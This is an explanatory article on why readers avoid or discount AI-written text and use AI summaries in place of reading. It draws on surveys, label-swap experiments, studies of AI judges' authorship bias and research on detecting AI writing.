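# Reader aversion to AI-written text and the use of AI summaries in place of reading

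## The two habits and where they came from

Reader aversion to AI-written text is the tendency of readers to give up on a text, or to think less of it, once they believe that a language model produced its wording. The use of AI summaries in place of reading is the habit of reading only a language model's summary of a text. Both habits spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Both are ways of not reading what somebody else has sent out, and the same person often has both.

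By October 2025, readers who refuse AI-written text were easy to find on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In a thread about the essay *It's insulting to read AI-generated blog posts*, one commenter described hitting the back button as soon as a page felt like AI. The commenter acknowledged that the page might just be mediocre human writing, but was content to leave either way.

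In the Open University's *Carry on Reading*, Lesley Fearn, a schoolteacher and affiliate researcher at the university, recalls finishing almost every book when books were expensive, sometimes out of stubbornness or guilt. Now that texts are endless and time is short, when one fails to engage, Fearn feels "entitled to stop and ask AI to summarise it". Fearn argues that scholars have always skimmed, and that a summary helps them decide what deserves a proper reading. Fearn also cites an opposing view from Sophie Scott, who argued on a BBC podcast that readers make something of their own by struggling with a difficult text, and that people who skip the struggle will be diminished. A related worry is dependence, where relying on a tool leaves a person less able or less willing to do the task without it.

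### From "tl;dr" to "ai;dr"

Readers were refusing to read AI-written text before the refusal had a name, "ai;dr", short for "ai, didn't read". The name is modelled on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"), which readers use to dismiss a long post and writers use to introduce a short version of their own. On 4 September 2024, a Mastodon user called holothuroid jokingly proposed, in the style of a draft technical specification, to extend "the tried tl;dr standard" with two new codes, "ai;dr" and "pw;dr", the second for text behind a paywall. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Initialism* that a member of the American Dialect Society's mailing list found the post in 2026.

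The joke took some eighteen months to catch on. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published a long letter that many people shared. According to *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026), a developer named David Minnigerode replied on Threads that the letter was "definitely tl;dr. But also kinda ai;dr", and winced at some of its sentences. Minnigerode offered no evidence for this suspicion beyond the letter's style, and nobody has established that a model produced any part of it.

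The word then spread quickly. On 11 February Kate McKean told readers on Bluesky that someone on Threads had just used "ai;dr" and that everyone should adopt it. O'Toole passed her post to the dialect list four days later as a sign of a continuing backlash. Two days after Minnigerode's reply, Hacker News had on its front page a post called "ai;dr", from the blog of a developer who writes under a pseudonym. Its author asked why anyone should read "something someone else couldn't be bothered to write". The technology site Futurism took up the term within the week, and the business magazine Fast Company followed with a column on 26 February. In August another post with the same title, by Rick Manelius, set off a second discussion on Hacker News, which Blodgett (2026), in *Have Your Claude Call My Claude*, compared to group therapy. By then the target was people who paste long chatbot output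 into a message and expect someone else to read it.

Readers who reply "tl;dr" object to a text's length, so a shorter version satisfies them, but those who reply "ai;dr" object to its origin, which shortening doesn't change. Furze describes their reasoning as being that nobody put in the effort of writing the text, so the reader has no obligation to it. Part of the objection is about whether a person vouches for the words and can answer questions about them. Origin is also harder to check than length. In *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, Alberto objects that readers mistake machine prose for human prose as easily as the reverse, and closes by saying that the essay itself was AI to some undisclosed degree. Furze adds that each reader who refuses suspect text is behaving sensibly, but that together they end up wrongly judging human writers to be AI because of their punctuation.

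Chatbots also let a "tl;dr" reader make a short version of a text in seconds. Before chatbots, such a reader had to hope that the writer would supply one.

### What the machine does, and what counts as its work

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It responds to a user's request by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. After the initial training, developers train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, which is one reason chatbot prose has a style that readers think they can recognise.

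Summarising is the same process with the source text placed before the request, so each new word depends on the source as well as the training. Older summarising software mostly copied out the sentences it scored as most important. A language model writes new sentences, so it can bring together an argument scattered over thirty pages, but it can also add claims that the source doesn't contain. Faithfulness is how closely a summary matches its source's claims and the strength of those claims. A reader who rejects a chatbot's article but requests a chatbot's summary is dealing with machine-written text both times, but the reader asked for the summary and someone else asked for the article.

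AI-generated text is text whose wording a language model produced, wherever the ideas came from. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and a model edited, or that a model drafted and a person rewrote. Furze describes a careful case of assistance in which a writer gives the model notes and research, dictates rough sections, rejects many of the model's suggestions and rewrites until the piece sounds right. Readers cannot see this work in the finished text. They may learn of a model's part from a label, and researchers call the resulting fall in their rating a disclosure penalty. They may also guess, as Minnigerode did. Here, "suspicion" means a reader's unprompted belief that a model had a part in an unlabelled text.

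### How much text, and how many readers

Readers who suspect AI use have some grounds. Furze cites an analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts in which researchers looked for words, such as "delves", that became much more frequent after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated from the excess over earlier years that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had been processed with a language model. This is a lower bound because the method misses abstracts that contain none of those words. The method also cannot distinguish light editing from full generation or identify which abstracts involved a model.

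Other estimates rest on classifying texts one at a time. The Fast Company column, which QOSHE's *'AI; didn't read'* (2026) reproduces, cites a 2024 study that found more than half of the long posts on LinkedIn were probably AI-assisted. Alberto quotes a report in The Atlantic on seven researchers who ran thousands of newspaper articles through Pangram, software that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. It flagged probable AI use across the American press, including the opinion pages of The New York Times. The accuracy of these counts depends on the classifier. The abstracts and the LinkedIn posts date from 2024 or before, when far fewer people used AI writing tools, so both figures are probably too low for late 2026.

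The best evidence on readers is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), by Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher. It covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the report, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, with quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning. Because this is not a random sample, the researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less. They compare years only for the six countries they have surveyed since 2024.

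Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 38% of respondents in that survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Many people also see AI summaries they didn't request. Some 57% had seen AI answers or summaries in the past week, largely through search engines. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, are the best known. A further 20% had come across a bullet-point AI summary of a news story.

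The 38% is not a count of people who have AI read for them. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) gives the 2024 wording of the question, which asked what respondents had "tried to use it for in the last week" and so included failed attempts. The category of getting information covered researching a topic, asking advice and much else. Only 8% of the 2025 sample had used AI to summarise a text, up from 5% in 2024.

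*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% of respondents in 2026 were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with news made by AI with some human oversight, and 67% with news made by humans. The 2025 question asked "how comfortable or uncomfortable are you with using news produced" in each of four ways, and 43% were comfortable with news written mostly by a journalist with some help from AI. Comfort also depended on the task. In 2025, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting a journalist's spelling and grammar, while 33% were comfortable with it writing the article. Many people seem to accept AI helping a journalist but not AI writing the news. However, the question measures only comfort, and people can be uncomfortable with an article and still read it to the end.

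The research on this unease also used AI. According to the notes on the 2026 report, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher used language models to help with analysis and drafting, and reviewed the results themselves. Abu-Fadel wrote the article by editing a language model's draft, and it still contains a sentence about what "the supplied source does not address".

If the two averages cover the same countries, at least 26% of people used AI for information that week but were not comfortable with all-AI news, since 38% used it and only 12% were comfortable. Some of these people were merely neutral or unsure. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports a similar combination in Britain, where half the public use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

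It is not necessarily hypocritical to dislike AI-written text and still use AI summaries. When asked in 2026 why they use AI, 64% of respondents chose faster or easier answers, and only 21% said that it was more reliable than other sources. In 2025, respondents tended to expect AI to make news cheaper to produce and less trustworthy, which Simon and colleagues took to mean that people see the gains going to publishers. Readers save time when they request a summary, but the newsroom saves it when it publishes an AI-written article. That difference would explain how one person can hold both attitudes, although the survey did not test the explanation.

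### A memo that passes through two machines

Both habits can appear in a single exchange at work. Suppose a manager has five points to make to the other teams and pastes them into a chatbot, which turns them into a two-page memo. A colleague who does not want to read two pages pastes the memo into another chatbot and gets five points back. The wording below is invented, but each change in it is a familiar kind.

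| The manager's points | The two-page memo | The colleague's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds tries the new booking system from 1 June | A phased rollout begins in Leeds on 1 June | The rollout starts in Leeds on 1 June |
| One branch tested it in March and took about a fifth less time per booking | Testing has shown a 20% gain in efficiency | The system is 20% more efficient |
| Not sure it copes with group bookings | The team will monitor group bookings closely | The team will monitor group bookings |
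| £4,000 for the trial, nothing agreed after that | An initial investment of £4,000 supports the first phase | (missing) |
| Tell me by Friday if June is bad for your team | Feedback is welcome throughout; on page two, a request to raise timing problems by Friday | Staff can give feedback |
| (nothing) | Three paragraphs on better service for customers | The system will improve service for customers |

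Both lists have five points, and only the first point is nearly the same in each. Something can go missing or creep in at every step:

1. **The manager makes notes.** The reasons for the trial stay in the manager's head. Nothing false has entered yet.
2. **The first model expands them.** It knows nothing about the booking system beyond some fifty words, so most of the two pages has to come from what memos usually contain. That is where the better service and the "phased rollout" come from. The doubt about group bookings turns into a promise to monitor them, and one branch's result becomes a general one, an error known as overgeneralisation.
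3. **The manager checks the memo, or glances at it and presses send.** A careful check would catch all of this, at the price of some of the time saved. Without one, the manager's name now stands under a promise that the manager never made.
4. **The second model condenses the memo.** The manager's own points and the padding have reached it in the same even prose, with nothing to mark which is which. It drops the budget, keeps a claim that the first model invented, and loses the Friday deadline among the pleasantries.
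5. **The colleague reads the summary.** It looks like a list of what the manager thinks, so the colleague has no reason to open the memo, and does not reply by Friday.

The exchange could have gone better. The first model might have asked for the system's name, which the notes left out, and the second might have put the deadline at the top. But the colleague cannot tell a good summary from a bad one without reading the memo. Even the memo would not reveal the manager's doubts, and the original notes would have taken about twenty seconds to read.

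## How an AI label changes the judgement of the same text

People who say in surveys that they are uncomfortable with AI-made news may dislike how it reads or where it comes from. Researchers can't separate these reasons with a survey, but they can by keeping a text the same and changing only what they tell readers about its author.

### One text, two claims about its author

In the simplest version of this experiment, the label swap, every participant reads the same text. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the text is identical, its quality cannot explain a difference in the answers. With enough participants, random assignment also makes differences between the readers an unlikely explanation. The difference can then be attributed to what readers believed about who wrote the text.

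Suppose that researchers instead handed out a journalist's article and a chatbot's article, each with a truthful label, and that readers preferred the journalist's. The chatbot's article might be worse, or readers might have marked it down because of the label. If R(text, label) is the average rating, the truthful comparison measures

R(human text, "human") − R(AI text, "AI"),

where the text and the label change together. The label swap measures

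R(text, "human") − R(text, "AI"),

where only the label changes. This second quantity is the disclosure penalty. To measure it, researchers have to deceive some of their participants, and they normally explain afterwards what they did.

### Poems and stories

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of label-swap experiments, 16 preregistered studies of creative writing with 27,491 participants. In most of them, participants read a short poem or story written by ChatGPT. Some read that the author was ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model", and others that it was a poet or "a participant in a prior study". Participants in the early experiments rated the text's creativity, quality and enjoyment on scales from 1 to 7, and those in later ones rated its general appeal. Saying that an AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, or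 about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, according to an announcement from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross (*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*).

The researchers spent most of the 16 experiments looking for conditions that would shrink the penalty. They tried first-person and third-person narrators, poems and prose, and stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not when they repeated the test with revised stories. Whether participants judged a text's artistry or its objective quality and coherence made no difference. Having participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities did not shrink the penalty either. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment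 and had no clear effect in two later ones.

The ChatGPT stories behind these results date from 2023 and 2024 and may have been weak, and a label might do less damage to a good story. The last experiment therefore used five winning entries from a short-story competition held between 2018 and 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Rated appeal still fell by 0.393 points when participants believed that an AI had written the story, and by 0.390 points when they believed that a person had written it using an AI. Two earlier experiments also found no significant difference between these descriptions. A writer who uses a model sparingly, and says only that AI helped, may therefore do no better with readers of fiction than one who had the model write everything.

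Raj and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the label's effect, and the most consistent was authenticity. Participants found a text less authentic when they thought an AI had written it, and once the researchers adjusted statistically for these ratings, the label had no significant negative effect of its own. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the sense of authenticity. A reader who has come to dislike a story may well rate it lower on every scale, including authenticity.

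A smaller experiment points to perceived effort as a possible factor. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) used two stories of about 200 words that Claude had written, and credited them to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody. The average rating on a 7-point scale was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author line, and chance could explain these differences. The labels had a much larger effect on how long participants thought the story had taken to write, typically 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. Participants who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, including those who believed that Claude had written it.

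Todasco and Cesare's result doesn't contradict the larger study by Raj and colleagues, although people often cite results like it to show that there is no penalty for an AI label. The story scored about 4% lower with the AI label than with the human label, which is close to the 6.2% gap that Raj and colleagues found, but 254 participants are too few to detect a gap of that size. Within the sample, participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, while those who were positive about AI showed no such preference.

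### Judging the person who used AI

At work, a reader usually knows who sent a text and may be judging that person as much as the writing. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines how much people trust someone who admits to using AI, for tasks including communications, data analysis and art. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in each. Students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading was 16% lower, investors' trust in a firm that disclosed AI use in its advertisements was 18% lower, and clients' trust in graphic designers was 20% lower.

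In the grading experiment, students trusted a teacher who admitted to grading with AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant, according to notes on the paper by Glessmer (2025), an academic. The teacher had delegated the work in both cases, so resentment of delegation alone does not explain the difference. Schilke and Reimann also found that people trusted a person who disclosed AI use less than an AI system doing the same task alone, which is hard to explain if people worry only that AI makes mistakes.

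Their explanation is that someone who discloses using AI seems to be breaking an unwritten rule about how the job is done. A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides this into three perceptions: that using AI is not the typical way to do the work, that the person is less committed to it, and that the result is less authentically theirs. They first looked for these concerns in written answers, then found in two experiments that disclosure strengthened all three and lowered trust. People apply the rule to others more readily than to themselves. Glessmer quotes the 2025 paper's finding that "individuals condemn others for using AI—even when doing so themselves".

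Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell further when someone else exposed their AI use, so a writer who stays silent also takes a risk.

### Apology letters and encyclopedia entries

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the penalty for an AI label depends on the writing's purpose and how much of it came from AI. GPT-4o wrote three texts for each of six purposes: to convince, to interact with somebody, to reflect on oneself, to describe, to explore a question, and to imagine. The texts included an apology letter, a diary entry and a tutorial on new equipment, and the researchers had them translated into Japanese.

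Each of 261 Japanese participants read four texts and rated the supposed author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, as well as their own wish to interact with the author again. They were then told that a certain percentage of the text "was generated or edited by AI". The percentage was random, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the software highlighted the corresponding sentences. Participants then rated the author again. AI had written every sentence, so the percentage changed only what readers believed about who wrote the text.

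The larger the percentage, the more the ratings fell on all five measures. Trust, caring and likability fell most for the texts written to interact with somebody (an email to an old friend, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital). On caring, scored from −18 to 18, these letters lost about 3 points more than the descriptive texts. Ratings of the author's competence, however, fell less for the letters than for the descriptive texts.

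The participants' comments suggest why. In 144 of the 929 comments, participants questioned the author's credibility or expertise, mostly in response to descriptive or exploratory texts. In another 82, they said that AI was out of place, mostly in response to letters and persuasive texts. One participant who learned that AI had produced 10% of an apology letter wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere". Another 103 comments were complaints about a lack of effort, 77 of them from readers told that AI had produced at least half of the text. But in the largest group, 183 comments, participants considered the AI use appropriate, usually because the share was small.

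Another 132 participants complained of mechanical or awkward style. Some may have noticed it on first reading, but they gave this explanation after learning about the AI, and the amount of AI in the text was the same whatever percentage they saw. Learning that a text is AI-written may therefore lead readers to find faults they had passed over, in which case their complaints about style would not reliably show what put them off.

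In Nakano and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves as more skilled with AI, such as in solving problems with it or recognising it, marked authors down less. These ratings may partly measure enthusiasm for AI. Other researchers have found that experience alone doesn't help much. Reimann told Ober that the loss of trust appeared "even with people who were very familiar with AI and used it frequently". However, a combined analysis of Reimann and colleagues' experiments showed that the loss was smaller, though still present, among people with favourable attitudes to technology. There is therefore better evidence that liking AI reduces the penalty than that using it does.

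### What readers take the label to mean

The label "AI-generated" is ambiguous, and an older study of news headlines found that it made readers more skeptical, but less so than the label "False". *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. In the first, run in 2023, participants saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Some versions came from journalists or fact-checked sources, and ChatGPT had rewritten others. An "AI" label lowered participants' ratings of accuracy and their willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or ChatGPT had written it. The label "False" lowered them by 9.33 points.

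In the second experiment, some participants read a definition of the label, which said that AI had either improved the text's clarity and style, written a first draft, or chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label reduced belief only for readers who got the last definition or none. Readers given no definition had apparently assumed that the article was fully automated.

This result seems to conflict with the later findings on fiction and on trust at work, where describing AI as a tool or a proofreader did not remove the penalty. The reason may be that people want different things from these kinds of text. Headline readers mainly want to know whether the headline is true, and human involvement offers some assurance of that. Readers of a short story or an apology also care whose thoughts and feelings it expresses, and knowing that a person checked the text helps less with that.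 Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same definitions to readers of all these kinds of writing.

Experiments with other informative texts have also found small penalties or none:

- Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people one human-written health news article. A line saying that the writer had used AI tools lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale.
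- In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people read texts marked as AI-made and 391 read the same kind of text with no source given. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust, interest or willingness to act on what they read.
- The researchers behind *Man vs. machine*, an experiment on research blog posts in eleven countries, report that participants did not distrust AI-written text when they knew its origin.

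The second of these compared an AI label with no label, whereas many of the experiments on fiction compared it with a human label. A human label can raise a text's standing, which may explain part of the gap between "human" and "AI" ratings in those experiments. In Nakano and colleagues' study, some participants who learned that AI had written 0% of a text rated the author higher than before and praised the author's intelligence and sincerity.

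### Ratings and choices

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people who give an AI-labelled story lower ratings also put less time or money into it. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, who read a short biography of the writer Jason Brown and then a story that GPT-4 had written in his style, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the participants learned that GPT-4 had written the story, and the others could reasonably assume that Brown had.

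The researchers interrupted the story halfway through and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the end, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out a text to read it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers had a computer pick a price at random, and participants whose limit was at least that high paid the random price and read the end. Participants therefore risked missing an ending they wanted if they named too low a limit, or paying more than it was worth to them if they named too high a limit.

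The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary between people), a modest but clear difference. Authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit fell the most. The label had no detectable effect on how much money or work people would give up for the ending. The two groups differed by 0.2 cents in the money they offered and by 0.04 minutes in the work. The AI group spent about 2% less time on the first half, which could be chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, an effect on willingness to pay of more than 0.18 standard deviations.

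The gap was widest among the people with the strongest opinions. When asked whether they would have paid a different amount for a story by the other kind of author, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of these said human writing is more meaningful, and many said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, people who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower and spent slightly less time on it than people who believed Brown had written it, but they offered about as much money and work for the ending.

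These results may not apply to readers who leave a page as soon as it feels like AI. Abel and Johnson note that participants had already read half of the story when they made their choice, so the result may not extend to the decision to start reading. By then a participant wants to know what happens to the professor, whoever wrote the story. They also note that people chose privately, while in public some might pay extra for human writing to signal their views. The AI group also seems to have read less carefully, since fewer of them could remember who had spoken a particular line. Participants were also paid to read, unlike someone who opens a blog post.

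In one of the 16 experiments on creative writing, 864 participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label made no significant difference to how many did. But the plain AI label also had no clear effect on ratings in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence on whether people who dislike AI writing act on that dislike.

In other settings the label does change behaviour as well as opinion. In *Human or machine?*, participants scored and corrected translations. They gave those labelled as AI an average of 12.35 out of 15, against 13.67 for those labelled as human, and made more corrections to the AI-labelled ones (7.48 against 6.35). However, their job was to find faults, while Abel and Johnson's participants were reading for the story.

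### When the reader is a language model

Developers use language models to score other models' output, and some schools and employers use them to grade essays or screen applications. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) compared how a label affects human and AI judges. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, saw Queneau's passage beside GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style.

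One group of judges saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages from each of the 14.

| How often judges chose the AI's passage | 556 people | 13 models | 14 models judging 14 models' passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
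| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Difference between swapped and correct labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages and the models had no preference. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The effect was larger in each of the 13 models than in people.

The models' reasons also changed with the label. In the second experiment the researchers compared 5,846 pairs of verdicts in which the same model judged the same two passages, first with the correct labels and then with the labels swapped. In 32.5% of the pairs the model switched to the other passage. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version under the correct labels and dismissed them as excessive under the swapped ones. Another exercise banned the letter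 "e", which GPT-4's attempt used nine times. The models chose this failed attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it 39% of the time under the AI label and 18% under the human label, although only about 30 people judged each version.

Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned their bias against machine writing from the human texts and ratings in their training, but they did not test this directly. The models showed the same bias when the labels read simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the label called the AI "award-winning", so the wording of the labels was not the cause. Haverals and Martin did not repeat this check with people, who saw Queneau's name on the human label. Some of the 13.7 points may therefore come from respect for a famous writer.

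The size of the models' bias probably also depends on the task. Cheong and colleagues had two small models rate their health article, and the disclosure line lowered its score by 0.112 points with one and 0.133 with the other, similar to the drop among human raters. Those models rated a single article on a scale, while the judge in Haverals and Martin's experiments had to pick a winner with both labels in view, where a slight bias can be enough to change the choice. The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so models in use at the end of 2026 may behave differently.

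### What label swaps leave out

Experiments that change only the label on a text cannot show how much readers react to real differences between human and AI writing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about earlier label experiments, most of which used only human-made items. In everyday reading, the label and the quality of the text both affect judgement, and their effects can be opposite. Altay and Gilardi's participants rated ChatGPT's versions of headlines as 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a 6-point scale when both were unlabelled. Labelling the ChatGPT versions as AI lowered their ratings by 0.17 points, which cancelled most of the advantage.

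Whether human or AI writing seems better also depends on the reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compare excerpts by expert human writers with excerpts by AI models. When the models had only a prompt to work from, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, with odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers preferred the AI excerpts, with odds of 1.8 to one. A trained reader who gives up on an AI-written story may therefore be right about its quality, and swapping the label would measure only the part of their dislike that comes from the label.

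Participants who see "written by AI" above a story may also guess that the study is about AI, and may then give the answer that seems expected or try hard to look fair. The risk is greater when the same person rates texts under both labels, as in the translation experiment. Cheong and colleagues first had each participant rate several articles by different authors, but dropped this design after participants in a pilot study realised that the researchers were measuring bias. In the final version each person saw one article, and only 1.1% guessed the purpose. However, that figure counts people who guessed that the study was about the author's race and gender, so it does not show how many suspected that it was about AI.

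Nakano and colleagues' design is more exposed to this problem. They told participants the aim of the study and that AI was involved, then immediately asked them the same questions again. Some of the fall in ratings may come from participants feeling that they ought to change their answers. Abel and Johnson's participants had less reason to give the expected answer when their own money and time were at stake, which may be one reason the penalty appeared in their ratings but not in their offers.

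Labels affect only readers who take them in. Of the 300 people whom Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not say afterwards who the supposed author was, although the name had appeared directly above a 200-word story. The researchers excluded these people, as planned. This gives a clearer measure of the label's effect on attentive readers, but it overstates the effect on everyone who sees a label, and it can unbalance the groups if people forget one label more often than another. A label that changes how readers judge a text may not change what they share or believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports limited effects beyond accuracy ratings, and Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which labels did not make policy messages less persuasive.

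The EEG paper's review of earlier research describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and said that either a person or an AI had written them. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, not when they thought every profile came from the same kind of author. Most label-swap experiments show each participant a single text, while people online see human and AI writing side by side, so these experiments may underestimate how much a label matters online.

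## Suspicion of unlabelled text and how often it is right

Most text online carries no label, so readers who wonder whether a model wrote it have to judge for themselves and may be wrong. The writer seldom gets a chance to reply, because readers who close the page rarely explain why.

A mistaken suspicion can still do harm. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' Airbnb experiments saw only human-written profiles, but they had less trust in the ones they suspected were written by AI. Furze adds that participants largely agreed on which profiles to suspect.

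Suspicion is hard to study because asking people whether a text is AI-written puts the idea into their heads. Book reviews avoid this problem. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. It flagged 38 reviews (4.4%), two of them by mistake. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and at most 5.7% (gardening) in the other seven categories. Dibia oversampled one-star reviews and chose those that other customers had voted most helpful, so these figures describe prominent complaints, not readers in general.

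Some reviewers had good grounds, such as one who complained of a herb guide with photos of the wrong plants and an author who did not seem to exist. But of the 36 real accusations, seven came with no evidence, eight rested mainly on prose style and seven on shallow content. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. All six accusations in the computer security category were against exam guides, which are formulaic because they follow published exam objectives. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" has become a way of calling a book generic. A reviewer who uses it that way may be right that the book is generic but wrong that AI wrote it.

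### The signs readers go by

For *It's Giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) asked 76 people, mostly university teachers and students, to judge who or what had written some anonymous research abstracts. Many began with a feeling they struggled to explain, and one found it "hard to say exactly what tipped me off". The signs they named included lists of three, stock verbs such as "leveraged", an off tone and prose that was "too slick". Several took correct grammar as a sign of AI and a dangling modifier as a sign of a student. An abstract that opened with a question seemed human to many of them. They also contradicted each other. One could not imagine AI using semicolons, while another thought students did not know how to use them.

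The most detailed catalogue is Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, which volunteer editors compile while cleaning up machine-written articles. They list sentences that inflate a subject's importance (a "pivotal moment"), comments on significance added with an "-ing" verb, opinions credited to unnamed experts, groups of three, and the "not just X, but Y" construction. They also sort stock words by period, placing "delve" and "tapestry" in 2023 and early 2024. By mid-2025 the list had shrunk to a few words like "highlighting" and "enhance". A reader who learned the signs in 2023 may therefore be looking for some that newer models no longer produce.

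Wikipedia's editors warn that people write this way too, since the models learned from human writing, and that one or two of the words may be a coincidence. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports their advice to look for several signs together. They are especially cautious about punctuation, and FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes their assurance that "No one is taking your em-dashes away".

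In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It* (2026), a writer who picked up the dash from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well* complains of hearing that it makes posts look generated. The writer accepts that models overuse the dash, but argues that it is evidence of AI use only when compared with the author's earlier habits. Readers who don't know the author's earlier work can't make that comparison.

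### Signs in a million texts and in one

The same difficulty explains why a sign of AI writing can be reliable for a large collection but poor for a single text. For example, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), the analysis of biomedical abstracts that Furze cites, found that "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as the trend of 2021 and 2022 predicted. "Potential" appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts, while from 2013 to 2019 no word exceeded its expected share by even one percentage point in any year. Chance cannot produce such gaps in a collection of more than a million abstracts a year.

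*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) refined the method to estimate the share of AI-assisted texts instead of only a minimum. It estimates that 31% of abstracts in open-access papers were AI-assisted in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. By then, 89% of papers showed signs of AI in at least one section. The estimates assume that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend, but some people have probably picked up words from chatbots.

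Their figures for the word "these" show that a single word is weak evidence of whether an abstract was AI-assisted. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. If 68% of abstracts were AI-assisted, the word must have appeared in about 58% of the assisted ones and 33% of the rest. Finding it in an abstract would then raise the probability of AI assistance only from 68% to 79%, and not finding it would lower the probability to 57%.

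Rare words are much stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, about 27 in every 28 abstracts that contained "delves" in the first half of 2024 would not have contained it without AI. The remaining one in 28 would have contained it anyway, so a reader who treated the word as proof of AI use would have wrongly suspected some authors. That reader would also have missed nearly all AI-assisted abstracts, because most did not use the word. The figure applies only to biomedical abstracts from those months.

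Where most texts are AI-assisted, suspicion is often right even if the reader has no skill at detecting AI. A reader who suspected every biomedical abstract from December 2025 of AI assistance would have been right about two-thirds of the time, though that assistance could have been anything from correcting grammar to writing the whole abstract.

### How well people can tell

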